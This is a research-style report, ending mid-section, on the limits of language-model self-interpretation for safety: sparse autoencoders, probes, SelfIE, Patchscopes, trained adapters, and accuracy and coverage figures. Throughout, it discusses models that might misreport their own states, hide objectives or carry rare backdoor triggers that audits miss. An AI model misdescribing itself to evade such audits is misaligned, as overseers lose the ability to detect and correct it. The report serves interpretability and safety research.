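# Limits of self-interpretation for AI safety: what models' descriptions of themselves leave out or get wrong

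## What self-interpretation is and the three questions it leaves open

Self-interpretation is a family of techniques in which a language model, or a trained copy of it, describes in words what the model's internal states contain. It is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Safety researchers care about it because a model's visible text can be a poor guide to the computation behind it. A model can write out a chain of reasoning that did not produce its answer, and in principle it can represent a goal or plan that never appears in its text. If researchers could translate the model's internal reasoning, goals and plans into plain English, they could compare them with the text users see.

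Models can now produce fluent and often correct descriptions of this kind. Researchers know much less about what the descriptions leave out and whether they would stay correct in a model that had learned to hide something.

### Activations, features and two tools for finding them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers that update it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the list as a shared channel that, at any layer, equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the earlier layers have added. Some layers bring in information from other tokens,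 so the activation for the last word of a sentence can hold a good deal of information about the whole sentence.

The numbers mean nothing to a human eye one by one. Researchers look instead for features, directions in the space of activations that stand for a concept or property. On the usual working assumption, an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

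Each φ is a direction, and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. Models appear to represent far more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat the weighted sum as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts with curved or otherwise more complicated shapes. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so the share of features described can't be calculated exactly.

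A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property from a model's activations. Probes take little compute and can be very accurate. In one case that Barez and colleagues recount, simple probes almost perfectly separated the inputs that triggered a model's hidden bad behaviour from other inputs. But a probe detects only the property someone thought to train it for, and its success shows that the information is present without showing that the model uses it.

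A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-part network that finds features in a model's activations without researchers having to choose a property in advance. The encoder turns an activation into a very long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the rest. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the active features, which pushes the network towards a fixed dictionary of reusable parts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The team warned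 against reading too much into the last three, since a model that represents lies isn't necessarily lying.

An SAE produces unlabeled directions, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate each one and write a label.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

In 2024 two groups proposed having a model describe its own activations in words. A chat model can summarise a passage in its prompt, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) replaces that passage with an activation, without any training. It first runs the model on an ordinary prompt and saves the activation to be interpreted. It then runs the same model on a second prompt, which contains a placeholder and the beginning of a reply that introduces a summary of the message. At an early layer, it overwrites the placeholder's activation with the saved one and lets the model continue the reply.

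They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with short texts from a text-based game, in which an object ends up in one of two states. From the activation at the object's last mention, the model picked the right state 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples did about as well.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing beyond the information in the activation. If the description reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained all of that, or only "Mount Everest", with the model adding the rest as a likely continuation. To address this, they gave each word of the description a relevancy score, which is the word's probability with the activation inserted minus its probability without it, given the same preceding words. A word the model would have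 written anyway scores near zero.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) generalized the idea in *Patchscopes*. Their method takes an activation from any layer, optionally transforms it, and inserts it into any layer of a second run on a different prompt, in the same model or another one. One of their prompts is a pattern of repetitions, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the activation inserted at the question mark, so the most likely continuation is a word for whatever the activation encodes. They used another prompt, designed to elicit descriptions of entities, on the last token of "Alexander the Great", moving from the early layers to the later ones. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The researchers note that the layers after the insertion can add information, so a correct description does not guarantee that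 the activation held all of it.

The explanations also depend on how strongly the direction is inserted. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted SAE directions into the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" at different strengths. Too weak a signal produced contradictory explanations, and too strong a signal produced empty ones, such as a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific", though all of them were fluent. Researchers call a fluent but false description given without intent to deceive confabulation, and here a badly chosen multiplier could be the cause.

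### Three kinds of reader

The target model is the model whose activations are being described, and the reader is whatever writes the description. In SelfIE, the reader is the unmodified target model. This is the strictest sense of "self", but the model produces the activation in one run and describes it in another. The second run receives only that one activation from the first, without its context, in a position normally occupied by a word.

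A reader can also be the target model with a small add-on. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) freeze the model's weights and train only an adapter that adjusts the activation before it enters the prompt. The target's own weights still generate the words, but the adapter is trained on labels from outside the model.

Most recent work uses a copy of the target model, fine-tuned on activations paired with text. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back, are both of this type. The copy, or reader, counts as "self" because it started as the target model. Pepper and colleagues describe "a spectrum of decreasing similarity" between reader and target as training proceeds. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context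 Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, classing these readers as external models and reserving the word "introspection" for a single model that interprets its own signals. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction but concede that it is blurry, because so many readers start as the target.

The label matters because of privileged access, the idea that a model has information about its own internals that an outside observer of its text lacks. If so, the reader most similar to the target model should interpret it best. The evidence in the survey by Barez and colleagues is mixed. Readers that start as copies of the target usually do better than readers built from other models. But in another experiment, models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models. Similarity may also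 be a disadvantage, because a reader that shares the target's weights could share whatever the target has learned about concealment.

### True, complete, and hard to corrupt

Pepper and colleagues reported a success with self-interpretation in February 2026, but they wrote in their paper's impact statement that even accurate self-interpretation "provides only partial visibility into model computations". Checking that labels match activation patterns does not guarantee that every safety-relevant feature gets a label, or that the method is robust against models that learn to produce misleading descriptions of themselves. They conclude that the method should complement other alignment approaches, not replace them.

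Self-interpretation leaves three questions open. The first is whether the model's descriptions are true. Accuracy measures this as the share of descriptions given that are true. The second is whether the descriptions cover what matters. Coverage measures this as the share of what matters inside the model that gets described. The third is whether the descriptions would stay true if the model had learned to mislead, and there is no settled measure for this.

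*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) raises the problem that a model's claim about itself can be true without arising from the fact it reports, because the model may have learned the claim separately, as a correlation. Such a claim will pass a test and then fail when circumstances change. Researchers want faithfulness, meaning that a description matches what the model computed and does not merely sound plausible.

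A high accuracy figure does not show how much a reader covers, because accuracy is calculated only from what the reader describes. A reader that describes only the obvious can be right every time. Omissions and inaccuracies also have different sources. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates descriptions that lose information from descriptions that add plausible details the activation does not support. The possible causes it lists include bottlenecks in the method and the reader's priors about language.

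*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measured both accuracy and coverage using Pythia-160M, a small open model that had been given extra training to make words from the context easier to recover from its activations. A separately trained reader then described those activations. Of its statements about context words, 44% were true, and it mentioned 29% of the content words in the context. A probe on the same activations, set to find the same share of words, was right about 80% of the time, so much of the information in the activations did not reach the reader's descriptions. Accuracy and coverage were both low here, but they were separate measurements, and a better score on one would not have indicated the score on the other.

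An accuracy test can miss a model that has learned to mislead, because it examines the model as it is now, on material where the tester already knows the answer. That material is mostly harmless, such as encyclopedia topics or features with existing labels. A model that misdescribed only a few of its states would score well on the rest, so we would expect a good score whether or not the model misleads. Barez and colleagues list confabulation and strategic misreporting as separate failures, but a single false sentence could come from either. Describing every feature would not solve the problem, because the descriptions of the few dangerous ones could still be false.

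### Ten features: an invented example

Some arithmetic shows how quickly respectable figures wear down. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader gives a description for 80% of a model's features, that chance alone decides which, and that ten particular features matter for safety. The chance that all ten get a description is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

On average two of the ten go missing. Now suppose that 95% of the descriptions given are also right, with the errors again falling at random. Each feature then has a 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 chance of a correct description, and the chance for all ten drops to

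0.76¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, or about 6%.

Even if every description were flawless, coverage would need to be about 93% for a 50% chance of catching all ten, and about 99% for a 90% chance.

If one description is enough to raise an alarm, the same assumptions give a much better result, because the chance that all ten features go undescribed is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So a reader like this could be a good way to notice trouble that involves many features at once, even though it may be a poor way to confirm that there is none. Barez and colleagues similarly consider models' reports on themselves useful for generating hypotheses but insufficient for showing that deceptive reasoning or a hidden objective is absent.

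The "at random" assumption is probably generous, though. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working features, and their largest had about 12 million. If each of the ten safety features had the same 60% chance of being found as a borough, the chance of finding all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

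Deception is a common theme in human writing, so an SAE may well learn a feature for it, but the trigger for one particular backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific input sets off, could be very rare. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and that the rare features vary most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the coverage of the training data as a bottleneck separate from the design of the dictionary, so a better design alone may not fix gaps in coverage.

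A missing feature does not always mean missing information, because several broader features can together identify a concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which jointly identify New York City. A reader that works on whole activations might pick up such a combination. But readers also miss some features, depending on the feature's kind as well as its rarity. When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted a feature that fires on words beginning with "Char", the model produced definitions that suited "charity" or "charming" instead of describing the spelling.

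If a model had learned to mislead, its false descriptions would fall on the ten features that matter, not at random. In a dictionary of a million features, those ten false descriptions would lower the measured accuracy by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

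## A frozen model that labels its own features

SelfIE needs no training, but its descriptions depend on how strongly researchers insert the activation, and a badly chosen strength produces fluent nonsense. Pepper and colleagues tried to fix this by placing a small trained adapter in front of the frozen model. Its simplest version is

*f*(*h*) = α*h* + *b*

Here *h* is the vector to describe, α is a single number that scales *h*, and *b* is a vector of the same length that the adapter adds to every input. For activations of length *d*, the adapter has *d* + 1 parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B that is 4,097, compared with the model's eight billion.

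The training data are pairs of vectors and known descriptions. The researchers put *f*(*h*) in place of a word in the question "What is the meaning of 'X'?" and adjusted α and *b* to raise the probability that the frozen model gave to the words of the known description. They trained some adapters on SAE features, each paired with a label from a language model, and others on about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. For each topic, they ran the prompt "Tell me about [topic]", took the activation at the end, subtracted the average over all topics, and paired the result with descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

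### What the adapter learns

On SAE features held out of training, the frozen model with no adapter gave a typical token of the correct label a probability of about 0.8%. Training α alone raised this to about 1.1%. Adding *b* raised it to about 17%, and the best of several larger adapters reached about 20%. *b* accounts for roughly 85% of the total improvement in training loss, which is the negative logarithm of these probabilities.

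But *b* is the same for every input, so it can't carry information about a particular feature. To see what it contributes, Pepper and colleagues gave the adapters a vector of zeros, which leaves only *b*. With an adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, the model still named a specific person, "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". With one trained on SAE features from the company Goodfire, it wrote "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". They also trained an adapter on labels in capital letters. When they inserted the vector weakly, every description came out in capitals, and when they inserted it strongly, almost none did. So *b* mostly conveys what a typical description looks like, and the specifics have to come from *h*.

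The training pairs also determine what the reader can describe. For 94% of held-out topics, the best Wikipedia adapter produced a description that matched the right topic out of about 50,000, compared with about 1% for the untrained method. But on one set of SAE features, the same adapter did worse than no adapter. Adapters trained on SAE features matched the right Wikipedia topic less than 9% of the time. A reader meant to describe goals or concealment would presumably need training pairs that include them, and someone would have to find and label those examples first.

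### Two ways to score a label

An SAE offers a way to check a label, because researchers can run any text through the model and see whether the feature fires.

In generation scoring, the model writes very short conversations that fit a feature's label, and the researchers run each one back through the model. The hit rate is the share of conversations in which the feature fires at least once, however weakly.

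In detection scoring, a judge model reads the label and a set of existing text snippets, and predicts which ones make the feature fire. The label's score is an F1 score, which combines the share of firing snippets that the judge finds with the share of its picks that are right. A perfect score is 1.

Pepper and colleagues ran both tests on held-out features of Llama-3.3-70B. For each feature, they scored six candidate labels from each method, then scored each method's best label again on a fresh run so that a lucky first score would not count.

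| Source of the label | Generation hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter (α*h* + *b* plus a low-rank term) | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Simple adapter (α*h* + *b*) | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Original label plus five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Original label, repeated six times | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Frozen model without an adapter | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The paper's headline result, 70% against 50%, compares the larger adapter with a single label repeated six times. The lead shrinks to about nine points when the comparison uses six different wordings of the label. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, the simple adapter had no lead, scoring 38.9% to the paraphrases' 39.1%. On the 70-billion-parameter model, though, both adapters clearly beat the labels they were trained on.

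An adapter can outperform the labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points. Automatic labels are noisy, and an adapter with few parameters can't reproduce each label's mistakes. But this only helps with mistakes that vary from label to label. If the labelling model consistently overlooked some aspect of the features, the adapter would learn to overlook it too.

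Feature #41101 in a Goodfire SAE shows the method at its best. Its original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", is so generic that 51 features share it, and its hit rate was 2%. Without an adapter, the model described the feature as "a small hill or mound of earth" at one insertion strength (0%) and as a device that detects and reports events at another (17%). With an adapter, it wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" and scored 100%. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but among 4,541 held-out features of the 8B model, they found 30 for which every wording of the original label scored zero out of ten while a description from self-interpretation scored ten out of ten.

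### What a good score establishes

A high hit rate shows that texts fitting the label make one particular direction fire, but not that the label covers everything that makes it fire, because all of the test texts come from the label. Suppose a feature fires on event listeners in code and also on the trigger phrase of a backdoor. A label that mentioned only event listeners could still score 100%. Detection scoring could expose the omission, but only if the snippets happened to include the trigger phrase.

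The two scores can rank the same labels in opposite orders. For feature #6603 in the 70B dictionary, the label "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had a hit rate of 100% and a detection score of zero, while "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had a hit rate of zero and a detection score of 0.86. This is one of the ten most extreme cases that Pepper and colleagues list. They see the variety of labels as an advantage, since narrow and broad labels suit different purposes. But an auditor who reads only one label would get a very different idea of the feature depending on which score was used to select it.

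Features can also fail to fire on texts that fit their labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. They showed a language model texts that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and checked whether the feature fired on those. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain the failures, since human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

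One known reason a feature fails to fire when its concept is present is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stops firing when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average, so enlarging a dictionary to fill its gaps may make its features less reliable. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" doesn't fire, that is only weak evidence that the request is harmless.

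Neither score tests whether the model uses the direction. Scoring only observes when the direction fires, so to test use, researchers would have to change or remove the direction and see whether the output changes. A description of when something fires can miss its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example involving a neuron, a single hidden unit that computes one number and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the activation. This neuron, in Llama-3.1-8B, pushes the output towards the word "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of question, about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

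Pepper and colleagues report 83% coverage for the simple adapter on the 70B model, meaning that for 83% of tested features, at least one candidate label made the feature fire at least once. This standard is low enough that the incorrect "device" description of #41101 would meet it. More importantly, every tested feature came from the SAE's own list, so a concept the SAE never learned would not lower the figure. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how much of what matters inside the model gets a description.

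### Looking for Plato

The paper's most safety-relevant experiment tests for a reasoning step that the model never writes down. Given the prompt "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the model answers "Athens". The natural way to reach that answer is to identify the author as Plato, whose name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Pepper and colleagues selected questions for which Llama-3.1-8B could name the intermediate entity when asked directly and could also answer the full question without writing out any steps. That left 5,546 questions, 12% of the original set, from which they sampled 500. For each one, they took activations from all 32 layers and about 20 token positions and generated ten descriptions of each activation, or about 6,400 descriptions per question. They counted a question as a success if any of its descriptions contained the name of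 the intermediate entity.

An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics succeeded on 455 of the 500 questions (91%), compared with 282 (56%) for the untrained method. An adapter trained on SAE features succeeded on 332, and it often failed because it described the current word instead of the larger meaning. Linear probes, one for each layer, reached about 86% on the same task, but they could only choose from a fixed set of entities. The adapter produces free text, which is an advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

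However, on the questions where both the trained and untrained methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions named the entity. For one question, that is about 270 descriptions that mention Plato and more than 6,100 that don't. Many of the others may accurately describe something else, such as the book or the current word. The scorer could ignore them because the correct entity was known in advance.

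An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to work out which of these names reflected the model's reasoning and which came from the adapter's own biases. Given little information, the Wikipedia adapter for Llama-3.1-8B tends to produce Russian writers and Soviet filmmakers, so a mention of Turgenev would be weaker evidence than a mention of Plato. The auditor could correct for this by counting how often each name appears on unrelated prompts. They could also search a single layer, using questions with known answers to identify a good one beforehand. At its best single layer, the adapter still found the entity for 73% of the questions, with about 200 descriptions per question instead of 6,400.

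Counting any single mention as a success is also generous. If a reader mentioned Plato in one of every 10,000 descriptions regardless of the input, the chance of at least one mention in 6,400 would be

1 − 0.9999⁶⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

A rate of 4% is far too high to be chance, so the method picks up a real signal. But an auditor should give little weight to a name that appears once or twice.

The successes might also occur because the reader works out the intermediate fact itself. As with Patchscopes, the layers after the insertion can add information, and the researchers deliberately chose questions where the model knows the intermediate fact. The reader might therefore write "Plato" when given an activation that contained only *The Republic*. The probes' results count against this as a full explanation, since a probe has no language model to fill in the missing step. Even if Plato is in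 the activation, the model might have reached "Athens" by another route. It would be much better evidence that the model used Plato if replacing him with another author in the activation changed the answer to that author's birthplace.

### Does a small adapter leave less room for error?

Pepper and colleagues argue that their approach has "fewer degrees of freedom for things to go wrong" than fine-tuning. Any trained reader can learn to write plausible descriptions that have little to do with the activation. A fine-tuned reader has millions of adjustable parameters that can store such shortcuts. The simple adapter scales every vector by the same amount and adds the same *b*, so it can't learn a rule like "if the vector looks like this, write that".

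The paper's experiments support the argument. The largest adapter, which multiplies *h* by a full matrix and has 16.8 million parameters, largely memorized its training set. On SAE features, it gave the tokens of the correct label a typical probability of about 53% in training but only about 17% on new features, no better than the simple adapter. The simple adapter showed almost no gap between training and new features. It also performed nearly as well on generation scoring as a lightly fine-tuned reader trained on the same data, reaching 59% against the reader's 62%.

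The argument applies less well to the 70% result, which came from the larger adapter in the table. That adapter has a low-rank term that treats some directions differently from others. On the 8B model, this term added between about 33,000 and two million parameters, depending on its size.

The adapter's small size limits only what can go wrong during its own training. It can't learn a special rule for deception features, but *b* could still push all descriptions towards harmless topics. The frozen model, with its billions of parameters, does most of the computation that turns a vector into words. If that model had already learned to describe some of its states misleadingly, freezing it would preserve the problem.

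### Gaps in the dictionary

Even a perfect reader of SAE features could only describe the features that the SAE had found. Whatever part of an activation the SAE fails to rebuild is its error:

error = activation − reconstruction

Researchers call this leftover part "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks it down for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B. A linear function of the original activation can predict a large part of the error, which suggests that the error has a regular structure. Large SAEs also tend to do badly on the same tokens that small SAEs rebuild badly. The rest of the error is nonlinear and seems to contain fewer features that a bigger dictionary could still learn. This nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

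Some gaps come from the choice of training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained up to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and they learned specific features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. An SAE trained on text about cyberattacks or deception might also find features that a general-purpose one misses, but researchers would have to know which subject to train it on, which is a problem if they are looking for something unexpected.

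Others may come from the shape of the features. Some concepts, such as positions on a circle, need more than one direction. An SAE can keep reducing its error by covering the circle with more and more narrow features, and may do so instead of learning rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a budget problem. Let the *i*-th most common concept occur with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*p*), and let the error on a concept fall as *n*^−*q* when it receives *n* dictionary entries. If *q* is smaller than *p*, the number of concepts found by a dictionary with *N* entries grows only as

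*N*^((1+*q*)/(1+*p*)),

which is slower than *N* itself. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. In some of their more realistic tests the effect disappeared, so this remains a possible cause of gaps and not an established one.

### 99.96% explained, a third missing

The usual measure of an SAE's quality is the fraction of variance explained, which runs from 0, for a reconstruction no better than the average activation, to 1, for a perfect one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this measure can be very misleading. In many models, a few numbers in the activation become enormous at certain tokens. A single direction can then hold nearly all of the variance, and an SAE that reconstructs that direction well scores near 1 even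 if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

Write *w* for the share of variance along the dominant direction. The total unexplained share is then a weighted average:

unexplained (total) = *w* × unexplained (dominant) + (1 − *w*) × unexplained (rest)

An SAE usually rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction held about 99.89% of the variance, leaving 0.11% for everything else. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained missed 33% of that remainder, which is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the reported score was 99.96%.

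The same effect makes the features that look most important unreliable. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 features by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the models with this problem. Even then, only 44% to 68% of all features in the dictionaries recurred.

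This instability may be less serious than it looks. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which individual features often did not recur, but the larger spaces they spanned mostly did. Two dictionaries may therefore capture much of the same information but divide it differently. An auditor should still treat a list of labelled features as one of several possible lists, and could train more than one SAE to see which findings recur.

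The 33% figure does not apply directly to Pepper and colleagues' results. Delisle and Tan also checked published SAEs, including the Llama Scope collection that Pepper and colleagues used for some of their experiments. For Llama Scope, leaving out the dominant direction raised the unexplained share by only a few percent of its value. For the Qwen Scope collection, it rose about a hundredfold, but almost all of the increase disappeared when they excluded the most extreme activations. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the model and on how researchers prepare the data, and readers can't tell from a high score alone which case applies.

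### Reading without a dictionary

Once trained, adapters don't need an SAE. Pepper and colleagues searched for intermediate entities using raw activations, and the adapter that did best was trained without any SAE features. Its training data came from Wikipedia topics, which require only the model itself. In principle, such an adapter could describe something that no SAE has found.

Descriptions of raw activations are harder to check than descriptions of SAE features. Generation scoring tests whether a feature fires on a text, and raw activations have no equivalent test. Pepper and colleagues could verify "Plato" only because they already knew the answer. They hope eventually to train models on verified self-descriptions, but that also requires a way to verify them. A raw activation also contains many things at once, and an adapter trained only on the question "What is the meaning of…?" gives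 no control over which of them the model describes. The researchers suggest training on a variety of questions instead.

Researchers could instead go back to the model's own neurons. Unlike SAE features, neurons can be listed completely, so researchers could calculate exactly what share has a description. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that about 90% in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

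*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on a newer Qwen model. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than telling apart two similar passages. The team also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that an auditor could concentrate on the strong activations, which the descriptions also predict best. But a rare behaviour could still depend on the weak activations, even if removing them barely changes the average loss.

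The number of neurons to read is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. Describing each neuron may be feasible, but understanding a single prediction would still mean combining many descriptions.

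Shone and Dunlap also report mixed results. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, which supports the idea that neurons are readable. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so even a complete set of neuron labels would not explain how the neurons work together. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons to detect harmful text. These did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which doesn't require describing everything in the model.

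Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved in this practical direction. Its long-term goal had been to break models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to immediate safety work, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

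## Models trained to explain their own computations and behaviour

Pepper and colleagues kept the target model frozen so that the reader would have little room to learn shortcuts. Other researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to explain it, or add weights that make the model describe its own habits. When such a reader answers correctly, it may have drawn on the target's internals, but it may also have worked out the answer from the text the target was processing or from general knowledge about how language models behave.

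An auditor gains little from explanations based on the text or on general knowledge about models. The auditor can already read the text, and general knowledge describes the typical model, whereas a model with a hidden objective or a backdoor is dangerous because it isn't typical. Several groups have therefore tested directly for privileged access by checking whether a model describes itself better than an outsider can.

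### Three tasks with checkable answers

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning models to explain both themselves and each other. The correct explanations came from existing interpretability techniques.

The first task is to say what a feature encodes. The researchers used SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects them. They trained the reader to write these labels much as Pepper and colleagues trained their adapter, but adjusted the reader's own weights. For features held out of training, a judge model scored how closely the description matched the label. Whole activations have no labels, so for those they used a simulator, a model that uses the description to predict how strongly the activation's direction will be present at each word of a text. The score is the correlation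 between these predictions and the true values.

The second task is to predict the result of activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal state and see whether the output changes. For example, the model might complete "Paris is the capital of" from a short list of permitted answers. The researchers replace its activation at one word, in one block of layers, with the activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The reader predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. The researchers balanced the data so that the answer changed in about half of the cases.

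In the third task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B". The reader has to predict what the model would have answered without the hint.

All scores in the table are out of 100. For patching and hint removal, the score is the percentage of predictions that were right about both whether the answer changed and what it changed to.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Untrained |
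|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Whole activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Hint removal | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hint removal | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

The model that explains itself scores highest in every row of the table. Training makes an even larger difference on the patching and hint tasks. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer actually changed about half the time.

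Many of the labels are poor, as in Pepper and colleagues' experiments, so the feature scores probably understate the readers' ability. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed about 43 of those scores to bad labels and only about 27 to the reader's mistakes.

### Where the advantage comes from

The feature task has no input text from which the explaining model could get the answer. But it does not show that a model has a view of itself that no other model could have. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, scored 77.0 when it explained Llama-3.1-8B, and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same, 76.2, when it explained itself. For Gemma-2-9B, the chat version gave better explanations than the target model itself, by 57% to 43%.

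Li and colleagues found that a reader generally did better the more its activations resembled the target's. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 on whole activations, but 33.8 after the researchers trained a layer to translate the small model's activations into its format. So at least part of the advantage seems to come from a shared format, which close relatives of the target also have. An auditor who doesn't trust the target to describe itself might be able to use one of those relatives instead.

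A shared format also reduces the number of labelled features needed for training. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on feature labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

On the patching task, much of the advantage may not come from reading activations. The researchers trained a version of the Qwen3-8B reader that never received the inserted activation, and its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than Llama-3.1-8B scored with the activation. In the half of cases where patching changes nothing, the right answer is what the model would normally say, which a copy of the model is well placed to predict. The same probably applies to hints, because a copy can answer the question without using the hint, and its answer will tend to match the target's.

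This is still a kind of self-knowledge, but the reader gets it by doing what the target would do, so it might not help with a state that the target never expresses in its answers.

### Readers that answer from their own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two activation readers on a common benchmark of facts, such as the currency of the United States. One reader was Patchscopes, and the other was a copy of the target model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The control was the same underlying model, given only the original text and the question, with no activations.

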